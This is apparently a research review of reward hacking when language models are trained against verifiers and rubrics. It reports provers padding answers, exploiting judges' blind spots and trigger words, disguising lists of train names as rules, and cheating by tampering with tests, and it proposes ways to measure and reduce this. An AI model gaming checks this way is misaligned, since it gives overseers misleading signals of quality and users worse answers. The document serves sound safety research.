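Training also improved Diagnosis. When the five models corrected sneaky answers using its reports instead of their own, each model's average success rate rose by 17 to 31 percentage points. GPT-4o's rose from 36 to 67 percent. But Sneaky wrote all of these errors, so the gains may not carry over to errors by other models.

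### Errors that are obvious to other checkers

With the fixed rater, the generator shifted toward a type of error that other checkers should easily recognize. Zou and colleagues explain that the rater tended to give high scores to answers that included an admission of error, or that reached the correct result and then replaced it with a wrong one. The generator had instructions to avoid obvious errors, but the reward evidently influenced it more.

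The share formula from earlier depends only on what this verifier accepts, regardless of how easily anyone else would spot the error. Making errors subtle helps the generator only if the verifier rejects obvious ones. The same could happen outside mathematics. For example, *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator of false statements with rewards from a frozen detector, so any peculiarity of that detector could shape what the generator writes.

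A second verifier from another developer may miss the same errors as the first, because different verifiers often share weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested three judges on wrong programs that a small model wrote before any training against a judge. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45 percent of them, the larger Qwen3-8B accepted 26 percent, and Gemma-3-12B, from another developer, accepted 60 percent. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted the same program about 7 percent of the time, but they did so 16 percent of the time.

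Those mistakes were unintentional, but the problem seems to persist when a model is trained against a judge. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites evidence that when the judge has no answer key, the wrong answers it accepts also fool judges from other model families. Whether a second judge helps may depend on why the first one accepts an error. A preference for answers that include an admission of error may be specific to one judge, but any judge that only reads code will struggle to find a bug that appears only when the program runs.

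## Training against rubrics

Sneaky provers and error generators earn their reward by being wrong. Most developers want good answers, but for a question such as what to do about a baby's fever they have no answer key, so many of them train the prover against a rubric. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the rubric's weight that those criteria carry:

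reward = (w_1 × g_1 + w_2 × g_2 + ...) / (w_1 + w_2 + ...)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge credits the criterion and 0 if it does not.

A rubric is in effect an error catalog. A criterion such as "states the dose" makes a missing dose a listed error, and a fault that breaks no criterion is uncatalogued. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks because the rubric covers only the capital's name.

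A fault that the rubric doesn't cover doesn't lower the reward, so it is in effect always accepted, however good the judge is. An answer can also score too well because the judge wrongly credits a listed criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for both problems in the same training runs.

### A weak judge and a strong one

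The researchers trained the prover, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three better models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to test questions against the same rubrics, but its grades didn't affect training. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 percent.

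Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Larger provers, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, were no less prone to the problem. Under the weak judge in medicine, their rate also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

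The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, whereas an acceptance rate is a share of faulty answers. The exploitation rate can therefore rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements run out. Both probably happened under the weak judge, since its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the prover's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

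### The same ways of fooling the judge

Across the four runs, the training judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong. The researchers clustered these sentences into three groups, and a smaller model assigned every case to a group.

| How the judge went wrong | Share of cases |
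|---|---|
| Credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them | 36.0% |
| Credited something that the answer only implied, or left out | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea, or the general topic, in place of the specific claim | 29.4% |

These shares hardly changed during training. They were similar in both subjects and for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produces more of the same kinds of exploitation rather than new kinds.

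The categories describe how the judge went wrong rather than what was wrong with the answer, so the mix of errors in the answers may have changed even though it appears to stay the same. GPT-5.4 was told to leave out the topic and any specific content, so the table could look the same if a prover stopped omitting doses and began omitting warnings. Because every case begins with a criterion on the rubric, an error the rubric doesn't cover, such as placing Paris in Asia, could never be counted.

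The count has two smaller weaknesses. It begins after the first 25 steps of training, so it could miss an early shift. The three shares also add up to 100 percent even though the sorting model could label cases "other", so either it never did or the researchers left those cases out.

### Higher scores for worse answers

To look for losses that the rubric doesn't cover, the researchers had the panel models compare the untrained model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

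The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A factual correctness score of 5 means one or two incorrect claims, and a score of 3 means three or four. So the average answer went from about one or two incorrect claims to somewhere between that and three or four.

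Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria into presence criteria, which require the answer to include something, and absence criteria, which require it to be free of errors or unwanted content. Presence criteria held 90.2 percent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 percent. People can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The answers nearly tripled in length.

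The mix of judging mistakes can stay stable while quality falls, because the rubric may not cover the faults that lower quality. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The untrained model meets three criteria and makes 10 claims, one of them false. The trained model meets four criteria and makes 30 claims, three of them false. No criterion covers any of the false claims. A judge that applies the rubric perfectly raises the reward from 0.3 to 0.4 without misjudging any criterion, even though the trained model makes two more false claims.

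This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary prover's faults can shift from listed to unlisted ones, since listed omissions became rarer while other faults became more common. But the added false claims may be the prover's usual kinds of mistake, made at the usual rate in longer answers. Among answers to the same question from different points in training, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the correlation with the proportion of claims that were incorrect was about zero.

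The rubrics also covered some of the loss, but with little weight. Criteria for correctness, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", made up 3.6 percent of the weight. The trained model met 39.1 percent of these criteria, compared with 36.2 percent for the untrained model, although its rating for factual correctness fell.

The instructions may help explain this disagreement. The researchers told the judges without a rubric to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained model's answers closely resembled those long lists with errors. The 78.4 percent therefore partly reflects what the researchers told the judges to value, though most readers of medical advice would probably want the same.

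The reversal was weaker on HealthBench questions. Where both methods gave a clear winner, the judges switched from the trained model to the untrained one on 33 percent of questions, compared with 70 percent in the original test, and the overall rating fell by 0.24. The researchers connect this to HealthBench's rubrics, in which absence criteria make up 22.5 percent of the weight. But these rubrics weren't used in training, and the judges that gave the overall rating didn't see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall in that rating. A more likely reason is that answers to these questions grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

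Overall quality fell less when the training judge was stronger. In GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. A stronger judge can therefore limit losses outside the listed criteria even if it checks only those criteria, perhaps because it gives less credit for vague additions.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel consists of models, which may share blind spots with the training judges. However, its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. They ran training only once per setting, and the link between presence criteria and lower quality is a correlation. Longer answers alone are weak evidence against rubrics, since the solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study also grew longer when training rewarded only a correct final answer.

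### Physicians' criteria kept out of training

If a prover gets worse in ways its training rubric doesn't cover, criteria it never trained on should reveal this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this on medical questions with two scores. The coverage score uses HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

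Training Qwen3-4B against rubrics raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to the prompt "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that a long answer should not hide the advice to seek care.

The study disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, attributing the problem to the weighted sum rather than to missing criteria. With a sum, a prover can make up for a missed decision with easier points. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point.

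Their remedy is to sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, each covering one phase of a medical protocol. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. If a group has four criteria and an answer fails two, meeting one more adds no credit. In the full version, a model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a clause on what counts as failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows results for these and other variants, each averaged over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

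| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus one new criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
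| Rewritten groups plus the new criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so missing criteria can't be the whole explanation. But adding a single criterion to the ordinary sum, for whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking, recovered 8.2 points. The two changes work well together, so the explanations seem complementary. The new criterion also covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so once it is added, much of the loss it prevents is no longer outside the rubric. No variant in the table restored appropriateness to its starting level.

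The size of the loss depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found a loss of 28.1 points. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a loss of 8.2 points on the same answers. The share of the physicians' criteria that this judge passed and DeepSeek failed rose from 27.5 percent before training to between 44 and 46 percent after. The prover seems to have learned to write answers that this family of judges passes even on criteria that were never part of its reward. A researcher who uses a judge from that family to search for uncatalogued errors could miss most of them.

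Not every subject shows a loss. The researchers also scored answers in four areas on general criteria, such as putting the main request first and avoiding repetition. Training with the weighted sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The study can't show whether the task or the style of rubric causes the difference. In science, the share of answers that avoided repetition and unhelpful material fell by about 35 points, while the share that answered the main request rose by 1. Most of the loss in science is therefore a loss of focus, which a catalog of reasoning errors wouldn't normally include.

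### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps each rubric unchanged but ignores a random 30 or 50 percent of its criteria at every training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Every criterion still counts over the course of training, but the method adds no new ones to the catalog.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions whose rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. With ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, its score from Claude had fallen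 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

Dropping half of the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points. In science, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 57.4 percent with dropout and 50.4 percent without it. In medicine, the averages were 30.1 percent with dropout and 28.2 percent without it. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the decline. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria in medicine gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

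The medical gains may be due to chance. Almost every setting had a single run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 percent in one run and 23.1 percent in the other, compared with 23.2 percent without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

In science, the improvement was largest on criteria requiring analysis. At step 600, the model trained without dropout met 41.9 percent of the criteria requiring a comparison, and the model trained with half the criteria dropped met 55.9 percent. For criteria requiring examples, the figures were 59.5 and 63.4 percent. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute this to training without dropout favoring templates with headers and lists over substance. Late in the training without dropout, every science answer reached the length limit, so some of the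 missing analysis may have been cut off.

### Revising the rubric during training

A prover can also improve until its rubric no longer helps it learn. In the common training method used in these studies, the prover writes several answers to each question and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it learns nothing from a criterion that every answer meets. *RARE* (2026) trained models to write video scripts and found that, as training went on, all eight answers received full credit on more and more of the initial criteria. At three checkpoints, the researchers continued training for 20 steps with either the original rubric or a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts each time, as judged by fixed measures. Twenty steps are too few to show whether a prover would then find new gaps in the rubric.

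In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) revise rubrics in response to the prover's errors. They first tested how often judges credit content that isn't there. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that a judge had accepted during training, deleting everything needed to meet one criterion and leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70 percent.

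These acceptance rates for a listed error are surprisingly high. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10 percent of all criteria when grading the untrained model's medical answers. Those answers failed roughly three-quarters of the criteria, so GPT-4o-mini accepted about one failure in seven. The deletion test used only answers that the judge had already credited, which probably explains much of why its rates are higher.

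The difference affects how strongly training selects for uncatalogued faults. If a judge accepts one listed omission in seven, an uncatalogued fault is about seven times as likely as a listed omission to go unpenalized. If the judge accepts 82 percent of listed omissions, that advantage almost disappears. Training may therefore favor uncatalogued faults at first, then lose that effect as the remaining listed omissions are increasingly ones the judge misses.

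After each stage of training, Fan and Yoon give more weight to the kinds of criteria the prover fails most often, and reword criteria that are too vague. For example, "considers the patient's location" becomes "asks for the patient's location". The revisions make the existing criteria harder to satisfy with vague text but can't add requirements. In the HealthBench data, 45 percent of the criteria changed at least once.

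The method raised Qwen3-4B's score on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions from 8.8 to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training on a fixed rubric. Another training algorithm with a fixed rubric did about as well, at 13.3. Retraining from scratch with the final rubric gave only 9.0, so the revised wording alone doesn't account for the gain.

The test questions were new, but their criteria were of the same kind as those used in training, so these scores can't show whether qualities outside the rubrics declined less. The reward also included checks for unsupported claims, relevance, coherence and concision, which in effect added criteria to every rubric. These checks cover most of the qualities that declined in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Removing the checks on evidence lowered the score by 1.2 points, but Fan and Yoon didn't test training without the checks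 on relevance, coherence and concision. They ran each setting once.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues try to extend the list before training begins. One model writes an answer that earns full marks despite a serious flaw, and another revises the rubric to catch the flaw. They repeat this for up to seven rounds. In the Paris example, the revised rubric also checks the additional fact. The number of criteria barely grows, from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one set of questions, so most revisions seem to sharpen or replace existing criteria.

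The researchers then trained three provers with these rubrics. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, won 39.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, against 40.0 percent when trained with rubrics from the best rival method. After a correction for length, it won 33.6 percent against 31.9. This suggests that the prover relied less on padding, but the researchers did not count the errors in its answers that the rubrics missed. The flaws used to repair the rubrics also came from a model instructed to find them, and a prover under long training may find others.

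## Experiments with deliberately flawed verifiers

Researchers who train a prover against an ordinary rubric have to search for the faults the rubric omits. If they build a flaw into the verifier, they already know which faults it will miss and can check whether the prover's errors shift toward those. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this on a task where a program can measure the faults in every answer exactly.

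### A verifier with one check removed

The prover, Qwen3-4B, has to explain why a security gate allowed or blocked an AI agent's action, such as sending an email. The gate decides by applying an ordered list of rules to ten facts about the action, including the user's role, the destination and the kind of data involved. The prover receives the rules, the facts and the decision, and writes an explanation of two to four sentences.

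The facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can try them all and find every smallest set of facts that settles a decision whatever the other facts are. An explanation can then go wrong by leaving out a fact that matters or by citing one that doesn't. Precision is the share of cited facts that matter, and recall is the share of one such set that the explanation cites. The true reward is

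F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Late in one training run, an explanation cited eight facts, of which three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues modified this exact verifier to make seven kinds of flawed verifier. The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision. It penalizes a missing reason but not an irrelevant one, so it resembles a verifier whose list omits one of two error types. A coarse verifier treats related facts, such as three flags for a message's contents, as interchangeable. A stale verifier uses a copy of the gate with one rule missing. Of the other four, one checks only recall, one checks only the stated decision, one makes random errors in identifying which facts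 the explanation cites, and one uses a language model to identify them.

Before training, the researchers tested the verifiers on prepared explanations with known faults. They measured selection error, the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true rewards differ, counting a tie as half. Suppose three of the ten facts determine a decision. An explanation that cites two of them has precision 1 and recall 0.67, for a true reward of 0.8. One that cites all ten facts has precision 0.3 and recall 1, for a true reward of 0.46. The sufficiency verifier scores the second explanation higher because all ten facts always determine the decision, while two of the three don't.

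A verifier is optimistic if it scores explanations above their true reward on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. The table gives both measures and the prover's true reward after 150 training steps, on gates not used in training. That reward started at 0.731. Where the table lists two rewards, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Average bias | True reward after training |
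|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | Optimistic | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Stated decision only | 0.453 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | Slightly optimistic | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Stale (one rule missing) | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language model as reader | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |
| Random misreading of 15% of facts | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.678 and 0.648 |

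### Padding

The prover exploited the sufficiency verifier by padding its explanations with irrelevant facts. The average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. True reward ended at 0.667 and 0.639, compared with an average of about 0.87 for the exact verifier. The sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.94 in the first run. The explanations got slightly shorter, so a check on length would have missed the problem. Training against recall alone also led to padding, and cited facts rose from 6.1 to 7.4.

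The sufficiency verifier would also have given full marks to a precise and complete explanation. Padding is probably safer for a prover that can't reliably identify which facts matter.

This is good evidence that a prover's errors can shift to a type that the verifier doesn't check. The study doesn't count missing and irrelevant facts separately for these test cases, but it reports precision and recall on five real security policies that the prover had not trained on. On those policies, training against the sufficiency verifier raised recall from 0.880 to 0.965 and left precision at 0.70. Irrelevant facts, the unlisted error, became a larger share of the prover's errors because it missed fewer facts, even though the proportion of its citations that were irrelevant stayed the same. This prover also had the highest average F1 of the six models compared, at 0.779, although the differences in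 F1 could be due to chance, so a single quality score can hide a shift toward errors outside the catalog.

### Gaps that did little harm

The coarse verifier can't detect whether an explanation names the right kind of message content, so it doesn't penalize confusing one kind with another. Naming the right kind earns the same reward, so training gives no incentive to name the wrong one. True reward ended at 0.844 and 0.806. The lower figure is 0.065 below the control average, slightly more than the 0.05 limit the researchers had set for a harmless flaw.

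The stale verifier did no clear harm either. In the gate used for the first tests, removing the most important rule changed 10 percent of all decisions but gave a selection error of only 0.042. Training compares several explanations of the same case, so if the verifier wrongly marks all of them down by the same amount, the better explanation still scores higher.

A gap in a verifier's list therefore leads to errors only if the verifier scores worse answers above better ones and the prover can produce those worse answers. The earlier argument about selection compared acceptance rates for listed and unlisted errors. These runs suggest that it is more useful to compare an unlisted error with the other answers the prover could write for the same problem.

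Selection error alone doesn't predict the damage. The verifier that checks only the stated decision has by far the highest selection error, but nearly every explanation states the decision correctly and gets the same score. In 137 of the 150 steps, the prover had nothing to learn from. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the loss of true reward with

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is selection error and u is the share of steps in which scores differed. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They explain that an optimistic verifier rewards a bad habit the prover can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes effort by marking down good answers. The formula fits 13 runs well, but the researchers derived it after those runs had finished.

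The effects had the same direction but different sizes when the researchers rewrote the training program and repeated the work with Qwen3-4B and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier lowered true reward in all ten new comparisons, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The loss exceeded two standard errors in seven comparisons. Padding appeared every time, and the coarse and stale verifiers again did little harm. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of selection error, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty range was 1.0 to 10.5.

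The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller losses, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for them. The prover's starting skill mattered in one comparison. Phi lost 0.017 at first, but 0.087 after more preparatory training on good explanations. Doubling the length of reinforcement learning for the less prepared version increased the padding without any measurable loss.

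### Random and systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues distinguish between random and systematic verifier errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the solution is correct. For example, a verifier might accept any wrong answer with a 20 percent chance. A systematic error depends on something in the problem or the solution, such as a particular word. A prover can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

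Two models were trained to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved in one attempt after training.

| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random 20% | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| A random 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Those within 10% of the correct number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
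| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The models started at 20.6 and 16.2 percent. Random acceptance did little harm because it treats every type of error alike, so training doesn't push the prover toward any particular type. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an experiment that shows the limits of this tolerance. Reversing the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about four points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent.

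The two trigger words had different effects because the models wrote different things with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" wrote the word before mostly sound arithmetic. Those rewarded for "python" wrote code they couldn't run, then made up its output.

Of these flaws, accepting near misses is the most similar to overlooking an ordinary reasoning error. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every answer, right or wrong, and the models stopped improving. A version that accepted near misses only on one side of the correct number did more harm, especially to OLMo, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

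### What a prover can reach

A prover can't exploit a gap in its verifier that it never finds during training. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a model already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word and learned as well as with a perfect verifier.

They also trained 51 copies of OLMo, each against a verifier that accepted any solution containing a particular three-word phrase. Solutions containing "Let me verify" or "Reason step by" were initially worse than average by about the same amount. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9 percent of solutions, and training made it rarer and left final accuracy at 89 percent. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent, and accuracy fell to 2 percent as the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. The other phrases broadly fit this pattern. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers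 tended to disappear before they could take over, but rare phrases associated with correct answers could spread along with those answers, and accuracy then stalled.

How often the verifier accepts "python" solutions also matters. When it accepted them only half of the time, the models didn't exploit the flaw. When it accepted them 80 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps, perhaps because correct answers, which the verifier always accepts, had become the more reliable way to get reward.

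Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar with rubrics. They added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had one chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a special format. They tested each feature on medical questions and on general instructions. Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus in six of these eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did so in the other two, and the researchers hypothesize that the rewarded behavior was too rare there.

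The prover exploited a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature tended to occur in good answers. On medical questions, exploitation began at step 68 for blessings, which were about equally common in good and poor answers, but took 460 steps to begin for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. With only six exploited settings and one model, the link between timing and good answers is suggestive at best.

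*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly changes the frequency of outputs that a model already produces. But other training can make a model capable of a new behavior. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

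### Correct labels without a rule

Verifiers can also miss errors because they check a proxy for the real goal. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple verifier checks only whether the proposed rule labels each train correctly. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without giving a general rule.

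To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and applied the answer again. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails. When they trained a model with the simple verifier, a growing share of its accepted answers failed the renaming check, starting partway through training. When they trained a copy of the same model with the renaming check as the reward, that share stayed close to zero. The check needs no catalog of ways to cheat because it tests a property that every real rule has.

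Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. GPT-5-mini gave 0 such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the problems. We would expect this from a prover that turns to an unlisted error when it can't find a correct solution. The GPT-4 models they tested gave none, but those models differ from GPT-5 in many ways besides their training against verifiers.

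In some answers, models disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars. The researchers suggest that training may have encouraged models to hide the shortcut. But the simple verifier accepts open and disguised lists alike, so it gives models no reason to prefer the disguise.

Moya and colleagues made a gap in the verifier especially easy to exploit. Their model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, and the researchers had already trained the model on examples that copied the wrong answer. After training against this verifier, the model had 99.4 percent of its answers accepted, but only 2.2 percent of all answers were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers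 in full and used the results to correct the training, accuracy reached 95.2 percent. Such checks can work against errors that nobody has listed, as long as the checker can recognize a correct answer.

### From planted gaps to an open list

A prover should likewise learn to make reasoning errors only if the verifier rewards them and the prover can find them, since this condition follows from how the training works. The shift may not happen at the same speed, though. Most of the planted gaps reward a simple habit that works on almost any problem, such as citing more facts or adding a word. Misapplying a theorem is harder to turn into a habit, because the prover needs a problem where the theorem seems to apply and has to write a different wrong step each time. Learning that the verifier accepted one misuse may not help it with the next.

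On the other hand, a real verifier probably has many gaps, and a prover needs to find only one. Verifiers with natural flaws have given mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which programming tests accepted some wrong programs, but the share of such programs did not grow over 800 training steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a prover against two process reward models. With the first, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never passed about 4 percent. With the second, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero.

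The models in this research are also similar. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a prover, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters.

The complete list of faults is the hardest part to carry over to other tasks. In the security task, a program can always determine whether a cited fact matters, but nobody has such a program for mathematical arguments in ordinary language. Selection error is also only as informative as the prepared answers used to measure it. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their tests, so they could see the sufficiency verifier's weakness before training began. If they had prepared only complete and incomplete explanations, the verifier would have ranked them well, and its selection error would not have revealed the weakness to padding.

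## How to compare optimized errors with honest ones

Without a program that can find every fault, researchers would have to collect wrong solutions from several provers, have people sort the errors, and work out how much of any difference comes from the verifier's list. No published study appears to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it.

### Four sources of wrong solutions

Researchers would need wrong solutions to the same problems from four sources:

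- the untrained prover, which makes honest mistakes
- the untrained prover again, keeping only the solutions that the verifier accepts
- a prover trained to give wrong answers, without a verifier
- a prover trained against the verifier

Comparing all of the untrained prover's errors with the subset the verifier accepts shows the effect of selection alone. The same model wrote both sets, so a difference in their mix of error types comes from the verifier accepting some types more often than others.

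Comparing the untrained prover's accepted errors with those of the prover trained against the verifier shows what training adds, such as kinds of error that the untrained prover almost never makes. Both sets should contain only errors that the verifier accepted, so researchers have to sample many solutions. If the verifier accepts one error in ten, they need about 3,000 wrong solutions from the untrained prover to get 300 accepted ones.

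A prover rewarded for wrong answers can pick up habits that don't come from training against a verifier. For example, when Zou and colleagues trained a generator with no opponent, it often reasoned correctly and then changed the result. Such a model is a good comparison for a sneaky prover.

An ordinary prover gets no reward for being wrong, so it needs a different comparison, with a copy trained in the same way but rewarded for correct answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used this control with two small provers on grade-school math. In the main runs, the reward came from a fixed judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The share of the smaller prover's wrong answers that one judge accepted rose from 27 to 86 percent. Early in training, the provers' random samples became more accurate under either kind of reward, mostly because each prover converged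 on the answers it was already most likely to give. This narrowing could change the mix of errors regardless of what the verifier accepts, and the copy rewarded for correct answers would show by how much.

The errors also have to come from attempts at the same problems. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) sorts the errors in failed proofs into four categories, and separately sorts the flawed proofs that models accept when they act as verifiers. But the two counts come from different benchmarks, so a difference between them could be due to the proofs rather than to what verifiers miss. The mix of errors also depends on the prover's skill. Reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps and false claims, made up 28 percent of GPT-5.5's errors and 46 percent of a weaker prover's.

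Because training also changes a prover's skill, researchers could compare errors only on problems that every prover still gets wrong. This comparison would leave out the problems where training helped, so they should also count errors per thousand problems across the whole set.

Some of the problems should be hard. The provers in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* exploited their judges on problems that the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, but not on problems it had solved five to seven times. Few answers to a hard problem earn any reward, so each accepted wrong answer had about 2.6 times as much influence on training as one on an easier problem. A test on easy problems could miss a shift that the same verifier would cause on harder ones.

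### Withholding each type in turn

If uncatalogued errors become more common after training, the reason may be that the verifier's catalog omits them or that they are harder to spot than catalogued errors. To separate the two explanations, researchers can train one verifier on the full catalog and, for each type of error in it, another verifier on the catalog without that type. They then train a copy of the same prover against each verifier.

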